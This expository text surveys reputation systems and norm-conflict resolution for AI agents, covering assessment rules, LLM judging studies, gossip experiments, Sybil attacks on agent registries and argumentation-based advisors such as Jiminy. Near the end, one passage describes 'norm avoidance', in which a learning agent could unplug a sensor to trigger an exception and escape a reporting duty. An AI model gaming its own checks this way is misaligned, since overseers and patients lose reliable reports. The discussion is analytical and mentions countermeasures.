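Refusing yields nothing, so helping is the better choice if γ*b* is greater than *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, agents cooperate as long as they value the next round at more than a third of the present one. The game must also have no known end. In a final round nobody has a reason to help, so agents have no reason to earn a good reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

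This strategy penalises every refusal, even a refusal to help a cheat. To treat some refusals as justified, agents need a more discriminating way to judge donors.

### Four assessment rules

An assessment rule determines what an observer thinks of a donor after the donor helps or refuses to help. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares four standard rules, which differ only in how they assess a donor whose partner has a bad reputation.

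| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

The vector lists the four verdicts in order, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Under image scoring, the verdict depends only on the act. Simple standing lets a donor refuse a bad partner without losing reputation, while stern judging requires the donor to refuse. Under shunning, any dealing with a bad partner, including refusal, damages the donor's reputation.

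Suppose that all agents share the same opinions and intend to help good partners and refuse bad ones. This behaviour is stable if helping a good partner improves a donor's reputation enough to be worth the cost, and helping a bad partner does not. Murase and Hilbe write the two conditions as

*b*[*R*(G, C) − *R*(G, D)] > *c* and *b*[*R*(B, C) − *R*(B, D)] < *c*,

where *R* is the probability that an observer considers the donor good. Its first argument is the partner's reputation (G or B), and its second is the donor's act, C for helping and D for refusing.

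Without errors, the first difference is 1 under every rule, and *b* is greater than *c*, so all four meet the first condition. The second difference is 1 for image scoring, 0 for simple standing and shunning, and −1 for stern judging. Image scoring therefore fails the second condition, because its donors gain by helping bad partners too, which leaves the group open to agents that never help anyone. Shunning meets both conditions, but one mistaken verdict can spread, because every donor that then deals with an agent wrongly judged bad is judged bad too. Only simple standing and stern judging sustain a high level of cooperation.

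### One refusal and two verdicts

Suppose the agents rate each other by different rules. The hospital's billing agent has a bad reputation with everyone because it never helps. It asks the monitoring agent to take over some of its work, and the monitoring agent refuses. An image scorer and a stern judge agree on all these facts, including the billing agent's reputation, but the image scorer considers the monitoring agent bad because it refused to help, while the stern judge considers it good because it refused a bad partner.

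In the next round, the monitoring agent needs help from a scheduling agent. If the scheduling agent is an image scorer, it shares its camp's opinion that the monitoring agent is bad, so it refuses. Both camps then think less of it, the other image scorers because it refused and the stern judges because it refused a partner they consider good. If the scheduling agent is a stern judge, it helps, and both camps approve.

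The disagreement spreads further if the monitoring agent helped the billing agent in the first round.

| Monitoring agent's act in round 1 | Opinion of the monitoring agent | Opinion of a scheduling agent that helps it | Opinion of a scheduling agent that refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the billing agent | Image scorers: bad; stern judges: good | Both: good | Both: bad |
| Helped the billing agent | Image scorers: good; stern judges: bad | Image scorers: good; stern judges: bad | Image scorers: bad; stern judges: good |

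In the lower row, the scheduling agent cannot satisfy both camps, and the camps will then disagree about anyone who deals with it.

Raters that follow the same rule can also come to disagree after a single mistake. If one stern judge wrongly hears that the monitoring agent helped the billing agent, it will disagree with the other stern judges about the monitoring agent, and then about any agent that helps or refuses to help it. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) describes how disagreements multiply in this way.

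### Private and shared opinions

How much harm these disagreements do depends on how often they occur. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by *h*G, the probability that one agent considers a third good, given that another agent does. Consider a donor among stern judges that meets a partner it considers good. If an observer agrees about the partner, helping improves the donor's reputation. If the observer considers the partner bad, helping damages it. When observers make a mistake with probability μ, Murase and Hilbe's formulas imply that helping pays only if

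*b*(1 − 2μ)(2*h*G − 1) > *c*.

With a benefit of twice the cost and 2% errors, *h*G has to exceed 0.76. If *h*G is 0.5, the left side is zero, and no benefit is large enough. Murase and Hilbe found an *h*G of 0.5 for stern judging when 100 agents all watched every interaction but formed their own opinions. Simple standing did much better in the same test, with an *h*G of about 0.98, because it approves of anything an agent does to a bad partner. Under these conditions, it can sustain cooperation if the benefit is between roughly one and two times the cost.

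Murase and Hilbe also prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent, which means that agents with some other strategy can always establish themselves. A donor then can't infer what observers think of its partner from its own opinion, so it does at least as well by treating everyone alike. Their proof leaves open whether a mixture of strategies could sustain cooperation. Gossip can increase agreement because agents adopt one another's opinions, but they may agree on a mistake. Finer scores than "good" and "bad" can also help, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*.

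*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) points out that image scoring behaves the same whether opinions are private or shared, because it ignores the recipient's reputation. Disagreement about partners therefore does not affect it, but for the same reason it does not distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one.

Real societies often lie between these extremes, with opinions shared within each camp but differing between camps. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin modelled this in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) with "gossip groups", whose members agree on everyone's reputation. They set the benefit of helping at twice the cost and the error rates at 2%. Under stern judging, the cooperation rate was 0.93 with one group and 0.71 with two equal groups. Each group considered 97% of its own members good but only 47% of the other's. Under simple standing,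 these percentages were 96% and 90%. Both groups used the same rule and differed only in their observations and mistakes, so agents that share an ethics can still form hostile camps.

### How language models judge help and refusal

Like the four rules, language models differ mainly in how they judge people who help or refuse a partner seen as bad. For *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (July 2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person, the donor, helping or refusing another. Each description told the model what opinion it already held of the person in need, and the model then had to judge the donor "good" or "bad". The descriptions varied in their wording, the kind of help and the names, which suggested different genders and cultural backgrounds.

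Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most models also approved of helping bad recipients but disagreed about whether refusing them was acceptable, which places them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule for bad recipients. Models from the same developer could differ considerably, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Nearly all models' verdicts also changed with the names and, even more, with the situation.

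To estimate the long-term effect on cooperation, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who all used the same judging rule and tended to copy strategies with high payoffs. The benefit of helping was five times the cost. With shared reputations, people helped in 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the language models' rules led to rates between 50% and 75%. The order changed with private reputations. Llama 3.3 70B, whose rule had produced the most cooperation among the selected models with shared reputations, now produced almost none, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose rule is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount.

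A developer therefore cannot choose the best rule without knowing how the agents will share their opinions. Pires and colleagues also told some of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, which moved them towards image scoring. This shift would help where opinions are private but would give up much of the cooperation possible with a shared reputation system.

The simulation assumed that everyone consults the same model, so it did not test a society in which some agents rely on Llama and others on Claude. In such a society, the raters would differ in their rules as well as their information. All 21 models date from early 2025 or before. Newer versions within a family tended to move from image scoring towards simple standing, so the distribution has probably changed since.

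### Gossip among self-interested language-model agents

In February 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested whether gossip can replace a central reputation system. Language-model agents told to maximise their own long-term payoff played the donation game, and no pair met twice. After each choice, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. All agents could read all earlier messages. The table shows the share of rounds in which donors helped, averaged over five runs.

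| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Gossip increased cooperation for every model, although the results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely between runs. When the instructions gave the game a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip, as the theory predicts. This suggests that reasoning models may free-ride in the public goods game because they follow incentives more closely. If so, a reputation system that rewards cooperation should work well on them.

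The prompts made the incentive easy to find by telling donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them and that future agents might act on it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) adds that this cooperation relies on social reasoning the models acquired in training, so the experiment shows what gossip contributes among agents that already understand reputation. The runs were also short. The reported scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times per run, although the prompt described the game as endless.

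Zhu and colleagues then added two agents that praised each other, criticised everyone else and never helped. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair, because they compared the messages with their own experience. But all the regular agents had the same objective, so the experiment does not show how gossip works between agents with different moral rules. If the rules differed, a critical message from a stern judge could mean that the donor had been generous to a cheat.

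### Gossip on a changing network

Agents sometimes miss messages, and the agents they talk to may change. In *Gossip Agents* (October 2026), Wu and Silva studied this with agents that learned by trial and error and did not use language models. Each agent formed opinions from what it saw and averaged them with those of agents within a set distance, which the researchers varied from zero to the whole population.

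Fifteen agents played 1,000 rounds of a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, at tables of five drawn at random before each round. Agents without reputations learned to defect, while agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. The distance over which agents gossiped made little difference, perhaps because agents that meet four others every round soon know most of the population at first hand.

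In a second game, Harvest, ten agents gathered apples that stopped growing back wherever the agents had picked them all. Agents could temporarily remove one another from play with a beam. The average return was about 50 apples per agent without reputations and above 110 with them. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the highest return and the most sustainable harvest but a less equal distribution. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then becomes a target for the whole population and has little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gains without this loss of equality.

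These agents had a direct reason to care about their reputation because it was part of their reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating against the same opponents. Reputation ranged from −1 to 1, so a good reputation could outweigh the gain from defecting even if no other agent reacted to it. The experiment therefore shows less about whether agents would come to value reputation by themselves. It also assumed truthful gossip and a single fixed assessment rule. In Harvest, for example, taking one of the last two apples in view counted as antisocial for everyone. If agents disagreed about that, population-wide gossip could expose a sincere minority to the same repeated exclusion.

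### What one score hides

Many reputation systems reduce all testimony to a single number. Suppose two equally large camps rate the physician's assistant, which shares records freely. It is approved by 9 in 10 raters in the camp that ranks health first and 1 in 10 in the camp that ranks privacy first. The average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which differs from each camp's approval rate by 0.4.

A measure of confidence does not solve this problem. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service through which agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Cairn gives an unrated agent a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0. Confidence equals *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the amount of recent evidence. The table applies this formula to 20 fresh ratings, ten from each camp.

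| Agent | Approval in the health camp | Approval in the privacy camp | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the camps | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Mediocre to everyone | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Unrated | None | None | 0.5 | 0 |

Confidence distinguishes the unrated agent from the others, but it cannot distinguish the divisive agent from the mediocre one. The spread of the ratings would not help either, because both agents have ten approvals and ten disapprovals. To tell them apart, a reader has to know which raters approved. If the camps differ in size, the score moves towards the larger camp's view. With four health raters for every privacy rater, the assistant would score 0.74, although its behaviour is the same.

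### Separate scores, similar raters and reasons

One remedy is a separate score for each value. If the assistant scores 0.9 on health and 0.1 on privacy, a reader who gives health 80% of the weight gets 0.74, and one who gives privacy 80% gets 0.26. This works if the camps agree on how well the assistant serves each value and differ only in how they rank the values. It does not help an image scorer and a stern judge, who would disagree about a refusal even if they were scoring only fairness.

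Separate scores also leave less evidence for each value. By Cairn's formula, 12 fresh ratings give a confidence of 0.8, but if they are split evenly among four values, each score rests on three ratings and has a confidence of 0.5. Somebody also has to choose the headings. Cairn has seven, including accuracy, cost and safety, but none for honesty or privacy. Raters must also use the same scale under each heading. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004, a protocol for public registries in which agents can collect feedback, and found that its scores were not comparable, even though reviewers could label what they were measuring.

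A system can instead give more weight to raters that resemble the reader. If a member of the health camp gives its own camp a weight of 1 and the other camp a weight of *w*, the assistant's score becomes

(0.9 + 0.1*w*)/(1 + *w*).

If the reader weights both camps' ratings equally (*w* = 1), the score is 0.5. It rises to 0.74 if *w* is 0.25 and to 0.9 if the reader ignores the other camp (*w* = 0). The reader only needs to compare past ratings, not understand anyone's ethics. But a newcomer has no past ratings to compare, and a dishonest agent can copy a camp's ratings until its members trust it.

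The greater problem is that camps may stop listening to each other. A health-camp agent that ignores the privacy camp also misses its warnings about plain fraud, which both camps condemn. Chard and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified persistent liars perfectly, scoring 1.00 on F1, which penalises both missed liars and false alarms. When agents dealt only with well-rated partners, the score fell to 0.07 because nobody gathered new evidence about the rest. A camp that avoids outsiders would likewise have little chance to discover that it had misjudged them.

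Kessinger and colleagues let groups prefer dealing with their own members. This restored cooperation under stern judging, in some cases with as many as five groups, but led to what they call tribalism. More insular agents also earned more, so insularity tended to spread unless dealings with outsiders were especially rewarding. The study did not model similarity weights, but agents that adjust these weights to improve their own results might also become more insular.

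Witnesses can also pass on reasons and let each reader apply its own rule. If the witness is an image scorer, "The monitoring agent is bad" misleads a stern judge. "The monitoring agent refused to help the billing agent, which never helps anyone" gives a stern judge and an image scorer what they need to reach their own verdicts. The message has to describe the billing agent's conduct, because "refused a bad partner" would again include the witness's opinion. Zhu and colleagues found some support for using words. When they replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed what the digits meant, and several models did worse even with that agreement.

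Reasons take longer to read and can disclose confidential facts. To explain why the assistant was wrong to share a record, a witness may have to reveal something about the patient. Relevant reasons can also be hard to find. Cairn stores raters' written explanations, which agents can search by describing a task. For most entities, the search placed the right entity in the top five results 72% of the time, but this fell to 34% for those with mostly negative reports, so an agent that relies on such a search may miss important warnings.

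A separate score for each value works well when raters share the same values but rank them differently. If they judge behaviour by different rules, readers need the reasons behind the ratings. When neither separate scores nor reasons are available, readers can usefully give more weight to raters similar to themselves, provided that they still give some weight to dissimilar raters and occasionally deal with them.

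### False testimony and fresh identities

All three remedies assume that there are raters and that they rate honestly. A dishonest rater can praise an accomplice or slander a rival, but a system can limit the damage by capping how much one rating changes a score. In Cairn, a single rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, so dishonest ratings fade over time, along with deserved praise.

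Such limits fail when there are enough liars. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that gave everyone the lowest rating did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system came to condemn nearly all the honest agents. The honest raters only had to report whether an answer was correct. Moral ratings can't be checked that way, so a system that follows the majority's ratings enforces the majority's ethics. If it discards raters who often disagree with the rest, it removes sincere dissenters along with slanderers, as reporter reliability scores do.

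One operator can create new identities, pose as many reviewers and produce a false majority, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated Sybil behaviour. Without those reviewers' feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, had no valid feedback left. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than one cent on the other two.

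When raters disagree about ethics, a detector that searches for coordinated ratings could wrongly flag honest agents as controlled by one operator. Twenty agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may give nearly identical ratings without coordinating.

An agent can also escape a bad record by registering a new identity. If newcomers start with a reputation score of 0.5 and a known cheat has 0.2, the cheat gains by registering again. Starting newcomers at zero removes this gain, but then honest newcomers may never find a first partner. A fee for each identity deters mass registration but is hardest on small operators.

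A platform could also accept ratings only with proof that the rater dealt with the agent, such as a record of payment. ERC-8004 allows reviewers to attach such proof but does not require it, and Xiong and colleagues found that feedback was rarely based on a verifiable interaction. Proof of payment does not depend on anyone's ethics, so requiring it excludes invented customers without excluding raters with minority views. A real customer can still lie about what happened, and an operator can pay its own agent to create the record.

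## Contradictory norms and how argument can settle them

Reputation can help the monitoring agent choose its partners, but the agent still has to decide what to do when two of its own norms contradict each other. For example, the hospital's reporting duty contradicts the data-protection norm when the patient refuses consent. Computer scientists have many methods for finding and removing such contradictions. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) surveyed these methods and found that moral questions came up "only peripherally, if at all". Formal argumentation suits moral questions better because it represents the reasons behind each norm and the objections to them.

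### Detecting a contradiction

Two norms conflict if complying with one violates the other. In a direct conflict, one norm obliges an agent to do something and another prohibits it from doing the same thing. In an indirect conflict, the norms apply to different but connected actions. For example, one norm might oblige the monitoring agent to send the physician a full daily log, while another prohibits it from revealing what the patient eats. These norms conflict because the log lists the patient's meals. A program can detect this conflict only if someone has told it that sending the log reveals the meals. Two obligations also conflict if the agent cannot fulfil both at once.

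Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, detect direct conflicts by writing norms as patterns of fixed terms and variables and checking whether the patterns match. For example, one norm might oblige every monitoring agent to report any dangerous reading to any physician, while another prohibits agent 7 from sending anything to Dr Lee. The patterns match if the sender is agent 7, the recipient is Dr Lee and the message is a dangerous reading, so the norms conflict only in that case. The patterns also include times, so the program does not report a conflict between norms that apply at different times. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not count a clash between a permission and a prohibition as a conflict, because the agent can avoid a violation by not using the permission.

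Agents create new norms as they act, for instance when a buyer accepts an offer and becomes obliged to pay. This makes it hard for designers to reach the ideal of finding every conflict before the system starts. Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007) showed in *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* that guaranteeing in advance that no conflict will arise is computationally intractable. Checking each new norm against the existing ones when it appears takes much less computation.

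### Deciding which norm gives way

Most of the methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed give one norm priority over the other. They often borrow three principles from law, which favour the norm from the higher authority, the more recent norm or the more specific one. These principles can conflict. For example, a national law of 2018 might prohibit disclosing health data without consent, while a hospital rule of 2025 obliges monitoring agents to report risky eating by diabetic patients. The first principle favours the national law, but the second favours the hospital rule.

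| Principle | Norm that prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | National law | Parliament outranks the hospital |
| Recency | Hospital rule | It is seven years newer |
| Specificity | Hospital rule | It covers only one kind of patient and one kind of information |

The designer therefore needs another rule to rank the principles. The principle of authority may not apply if the conflicting norms come from two independent firms.

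Some designs let the agent choose which of two contradictory norms to follow. In one, the agent adds its motivation for complying with the first norm to its motivation for violating the second, does the same with the norms swapped, and picks the option with the higher total. Two agents with different ethics can resolve the same conflict in opposite ways, so this method helps each agent act but does not give them a common rule.

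### Narrowing a prohibition

A program can also keep both norms but narrow one of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues do this with a technique from earlier work by Vasconcelos, Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman. In their example, agent a1 has broken a contract with agent a2. The marketplace prohibits a1 from paying a2 for any item at any price, to stop a1 from taking on new obligations to a2 until it has met its old ones. But a1 still owes a2 €2 for item 1 and €20 for item 10, and the ban would stop it from paying these debts.

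The ban has the pattern pay(*X*, *Y*), where *X* is the item and *Y* the price. It matches the first debt if *X* = 1 and *Y* = 2, and the second if *X* = 10 and *Y* = 20. Leaving out the times, which the program also records, the narrowed norm is

prohibited: pay(*X*, *Y*), except where (*X*, *Y*) is (1, 2) or (10, 20).

Agent a1 can now pay its debts, but it still may not buy item 11 or pay €3 for item 1. If it acquires another obligation that conflicts with the ban, the program adds another exception. An exception to a ban on a single, fully specified act would leave nothing banned, so the program drops the ban instead.

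In this example, the exceptions serve the purpose of the ban, since the marketplace wants a1 to pay its old debts. Exceptions would instead weaken the ban on disclosing the patient's data, because the program would exempt every disclosure that the hospital demands. If the hospital later obliged the agent to send records to an insurer, the program would exempt those disclosures too. Under this policy an obligation always overrides a prohibition, so anyone who can create obligations can make any ban ineffective. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that designers could narrow the obligation instead. The algorithm works equally well either way, so the designer has to decide which norm matters more.

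### Which arguments survive

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out the result of a debate without examining what is inside each argument. He represented the debate as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, quotes the saying that Dung used to summarise the idea: "The one who has the last word laughs best". Suppose the monitoring agent considers four arguments:

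- A: It should keep quiet about the patient's condition, because the patient asked it to.
- B: It should report, because last night's glucose reading was dangerous. This attacks A.
- C: The sensor was faulty last night. This attacks B.
- D: A second sensor gave the same reading. This attacks C.

Nothing attacks D, so the agent accepts D and rejects C. D thereby defends B against C, leaving B with no surviving attacker, so the agent accepts B and rejects A.

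Dung's definitions extend this reasoning to any graph. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members, and a complete set is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The smallest complete set is the grounded extension. A complete set that is not contained in a larger complete set is a preferred extension. In the example, {B, D} is both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension.

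The result is less clear if arguments attack each other. Suppose nobody disputes the reading, so only A and B remain, and the patient's side replies that confidentiality outweighs the danger. Now A also attacks B. Each argument defends itself against the other, so {A} and {B} are both preferred extensions, while the grounded extension is empty. The moral dispute therefore remains a tie, even though the second sensor could settle the dispute about the facts.

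### Ranking the values behind arguments

Value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon pioneered, can break ties between conflicting arguments. Each argument promotes a value, and each agent ranks the values. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the agent ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Suppose argument A promotes privacy, argument B promotes health, and they attack each other. An agent that ranks health first accepts only B, and an agent that ranks privacy first accepts only A.

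To reach a joint result, agents with different rankings can combine either their rankings or their lists of successful attacks. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, compare the two methods in a debate about banning diesel cars from cities. Four of their seven arguments determine the verdict on the ban:

- Ban: Diesel cars should be banned (environment).
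- Cost: Artisans cannot afford to replace their cars (fairness). This attacks the ban.
- Subsidy: The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans (fairness). This attacks the cost argument.
- Budget: There is no money for extra spending (economy). This attacks the subsidy.

Three experts rank four values. Lisowski and colleagues combine the rankings with the Borda rule, which here gives a value three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and efficient infrastructure 2.

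| Ranking, highest value first | Subsidy | Cost | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expert 2: economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Expert 3: fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Combined: economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

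Two of the three experts accept the ban, but the group rejects it when all three rankings are combined. Expert 2 agrees that the subsidy is unaffordable but thinks the environment matters more than the cost to artisans. Expert 3 thinks the cost to artisans would matter more, but that a subsidy would cover it. The combined ranking keeps Expert 2's view of the subsidy and Expert 3's view of the cost to artisans, which leaves out each expert's reason for accepting the ban. If the experts instead keep every attack that most of them consider successful, they get the same graph and reject the ban again. They would have approved it in a direct vote. The same kind of mismatch arises in voting on moral judgements.

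Combining agents' judgments one attack at a time can produce a graph that no ranking of values supports. Suppose an argument from health attacks one from privacy, which attacks one from honesty, which attacks the one from health. Three agents each consider a different one of these attacks successful and reject the other two. Each attack then has only one supporter, so a majority vote removes all three. But removing them all would require privacy to rank above health, health above honesty, and honesty above privacy, which is circular.

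Lisowski and colleagues prove that, with three or more values, no rule for combining graphs can meet three conditions and still guarantee a result that some ranking supports. The conditions are that the rule keeps every attack that all agents accept, decides on each attack only by who accepts it, and gives no single agent the power to dictate the result. The proof uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining rankings.

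Combining the rankings directly always gives a consistent graph, but the agents have to disclose their rankings. If they disclose only which attacks they accept, others may not be able to work out the rankings, because several rankings can lead to the same graph. Both methods also assume that the agents agree on which value each argument promotes, but agents with different ethics may not agree on this.

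### The Jiminy advisor in a smart home

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) apply argumentation to a device that must take several parties' norms into account. They name their design after the cricket that acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The device cannot consult its manufacturer or a lawyer whenever a moral question comes up, so each party has an "avatar", a program that contains the party's norms and argues on its behalf.

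In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can ignore the smoke, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The avatars and the home's own sensors supply five arguments.

| Source | Argument | Argument it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | This is bad behaviour, so the home should alert the parents and leave out the police | Law's |
| Law | A minor is doing something illegal, so the home should alert the police | Parents' and manufacturer's |
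| Manufacturer | The home should protect its customers' privacy and not report them unless the law requires it | Law's |
| Child | Smoking marijuana for medical reasons is not illegal behaviour | Law's |
| Home's sensors | The child is smoking for recreation | Child's |

The sensors' argument defeats the child's, which leaves two preferred extensions. One contains the arguments of the law and the sensors, so the home would call the police. The other contains the arguments of the parents, the manufacturer and the sensors, so the home would not call them.

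To choose between them, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of values with legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customer's good and health. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if every value in the second set is matched or outranked by some value in the first. The law's side has legality, so it wins, and the home calls the police.

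When all the values stand in a single order, this principle, despite its name, compares only the highest value on each side. The parents and the manufacturer appeal to five values between them, but legality ranks above all five, so the home calls the police. If privacy ranked above legality, the home would not call them. Liao and colleagues also compared the sets using the elitist principle, which left the two sides tied.

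### Combining norms and deciding who prevails

The later version of Jiminy, described in *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), no longer requires a ranking of values. The advisor still starts by comparing the parties' arguments. If a dilemma remains, it combines all the parties' norms, so that an argument can draw on norms from more than one party. If that doesn't resolve it either, the advisor applies rules about which party prevails in which circumstances.

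In the smart home, comparing the arguments leaves open whether to call the police. The manufacturer's norm against reporting customers has an exception for reports required by law, and the law requires this one. If the advisor combines these norms, the manufacturer no longer objects, but the parents still do. The advisor then needs a rule about who prevails. Liao and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the law could override the other parties in a life-threatening situation. That rule would not apply to a teenager smoking marijuana, so the home would need another one, perhaps in the parents' favour.

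Their worked example is a smart speaker in Norway that overhears evidence of a grave danger to society. The law's norms require legal compliance and, for firms doing business in Norway, compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation. The user's norms require the speaker to protect privacy but also to report grave dangers. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission if it detects such a danger.

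| Stage | Unresolved conflicts between obligations |
|---|---|
| Each party's arguments on their own | 3 |
| All arguments compared | 2 |
| All norms combined | 5 |
| Rules about who prevails | 0 |

Combining the norms made the disagreement worse. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there, so the GDPR requirement now applied. This created a new argument against collecting data without permission and brought back two earlier conflicts. In a variant of the example, the law did not require GDPR compliance and instead permitted the speaker not to protect privacy. Combining the norms then resolved every conflict, because a permission works as an exception and overrides the obligations it contradicts. Combining norms can therefore help if one party knows of an exception that the others have missed, but it can also add new objections.

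In the original example, the advisor finally applies two rules. The law prevails over the manufacturer if a device collects data, and over the user if there is a grave danger. The speaker therefore obeys the law, complies with the GDPR and reports the danger, but it does not protect the user's privacy. This is odd, since the GDPR is itself a privacy law. It happens because the example treats "comply with the law" and "protect the privacy of users" as contradictory from the start. The parties share one list of what contradicts what, so whoever writes that list can influence the result as much as any norm does.

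The advisor can explain its recommendation by tracing which arguments defeated which. A user who asks why the speaker made the report would learn that the legal argument defeated the privacy argument because a rule gave the law priority. The user would then know which rule to challenge, but the explanation does not justify the rule.

### Teaching the norms to a learning agent

Jiminy selects among the actions available now, and it performs poorly when their consequences are uncertain. In a thesis presented in March 2026, Alcaraz therefore combines it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The system, π-NoCCHIO, builds on an earlier design by Neufeld. Neufeld's agent estimates the expected reward and number of norm violations for each action. It discards actions whose expected violations exceed a threshold, then chooses the remaining action with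 the highest expected reward. For example, a taxi agent might expect a reward of 10 and 0.6 violations from speeding, and a reward of 7 and no violations from obeying the speed limit. If the threshold is below 0.6, the agent obeys the speed limit.

Neufeld's agent takes its norms as given. In π-NoCCHIO, avatars like Jiminy's argue about whether each norm applies in the current situation. A norm such as the prohibition of speeding has its own graph of arguments, some of which can defeat the norm and others reinstate it. The agent learns from the violations that remain after this debate, so it does not have to treat a justified exception as a violation.

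Alcaraz tested the system in simulated taxi environments and measured reward and the number of violations during training for two versions of the rule that selects actions. These measurements can show whether an agent learns to follow the norms that the avatars uphold, but not whether the avatars represent their parties correctly.

A learning agent may also find ways around a norm, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Suppose the monitoring agent must report dangerous readings unless the sensor is faulty. If reports lower its reward, it could learn to unplug the sensor. It would then have a valid argument against every report and no violations on its record. An agent that can create the conditions for an exception can escape the norm at any time, so the thesis proposes and tests countermeasures.

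### Where the avatars' norms come from

Someone has to supply each avatar's norms. Laws already exist as text, but Liao and colleagues expect that manufacturers and users will have to write down their own norms, and they call the form of such a document an open problem. Exceptions are even harder to collect than norms. The parents may be sure they don't want the home to call the police, but they may be unable to list every situation in which they would change their minds.

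Alcaraz developed an algorithm that infers these reasons from recorded cases. The thesis compares its accuracy in classifying cases with that of a standard classifier on several datasets. High accuracy would be useful, but it would not prove that the algorithm had found a party's real reasons. Two different sets of reasons can fit the same record, as Little John's and Friar Tuck's rules do, and the avatar might then misjudge the first case where they lead to different decisions.

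A party also gives up some control when an avatar represents it. As Alcaraz points out, a manufacturer may not want to reveal trade secrets or private agreements that affect its norms. In a live debate, the manufacturer could choose which arguments to put forward and when, but an avatar with a fixed set of norms cannot make those choices for it.

### Who sets the final priority

The ranking of values decided whether the police were called in the smart home example, and the rules about who prevails decided whether the smart speaker's user kept any privacy. Both versions of Jiminy take these priorities as given. In 2019, Liao and colleagues suggested that users could rank the values for devices that cannot do much harm, and that certification authorities might rank them for other devices. They also suggested settling the ranking through another layer of argument, but the parties could disagree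 about the priorities in that layer too.

The later version has one safeguard against parties that try to raise their own priority. A priority rule takes effect only if the facts that trigger it survive the debate without help from that rule. For example, the law's avatar cannot declare a situation life-threatening and then use the resulting priority to defeat everyone who disputes that claim.

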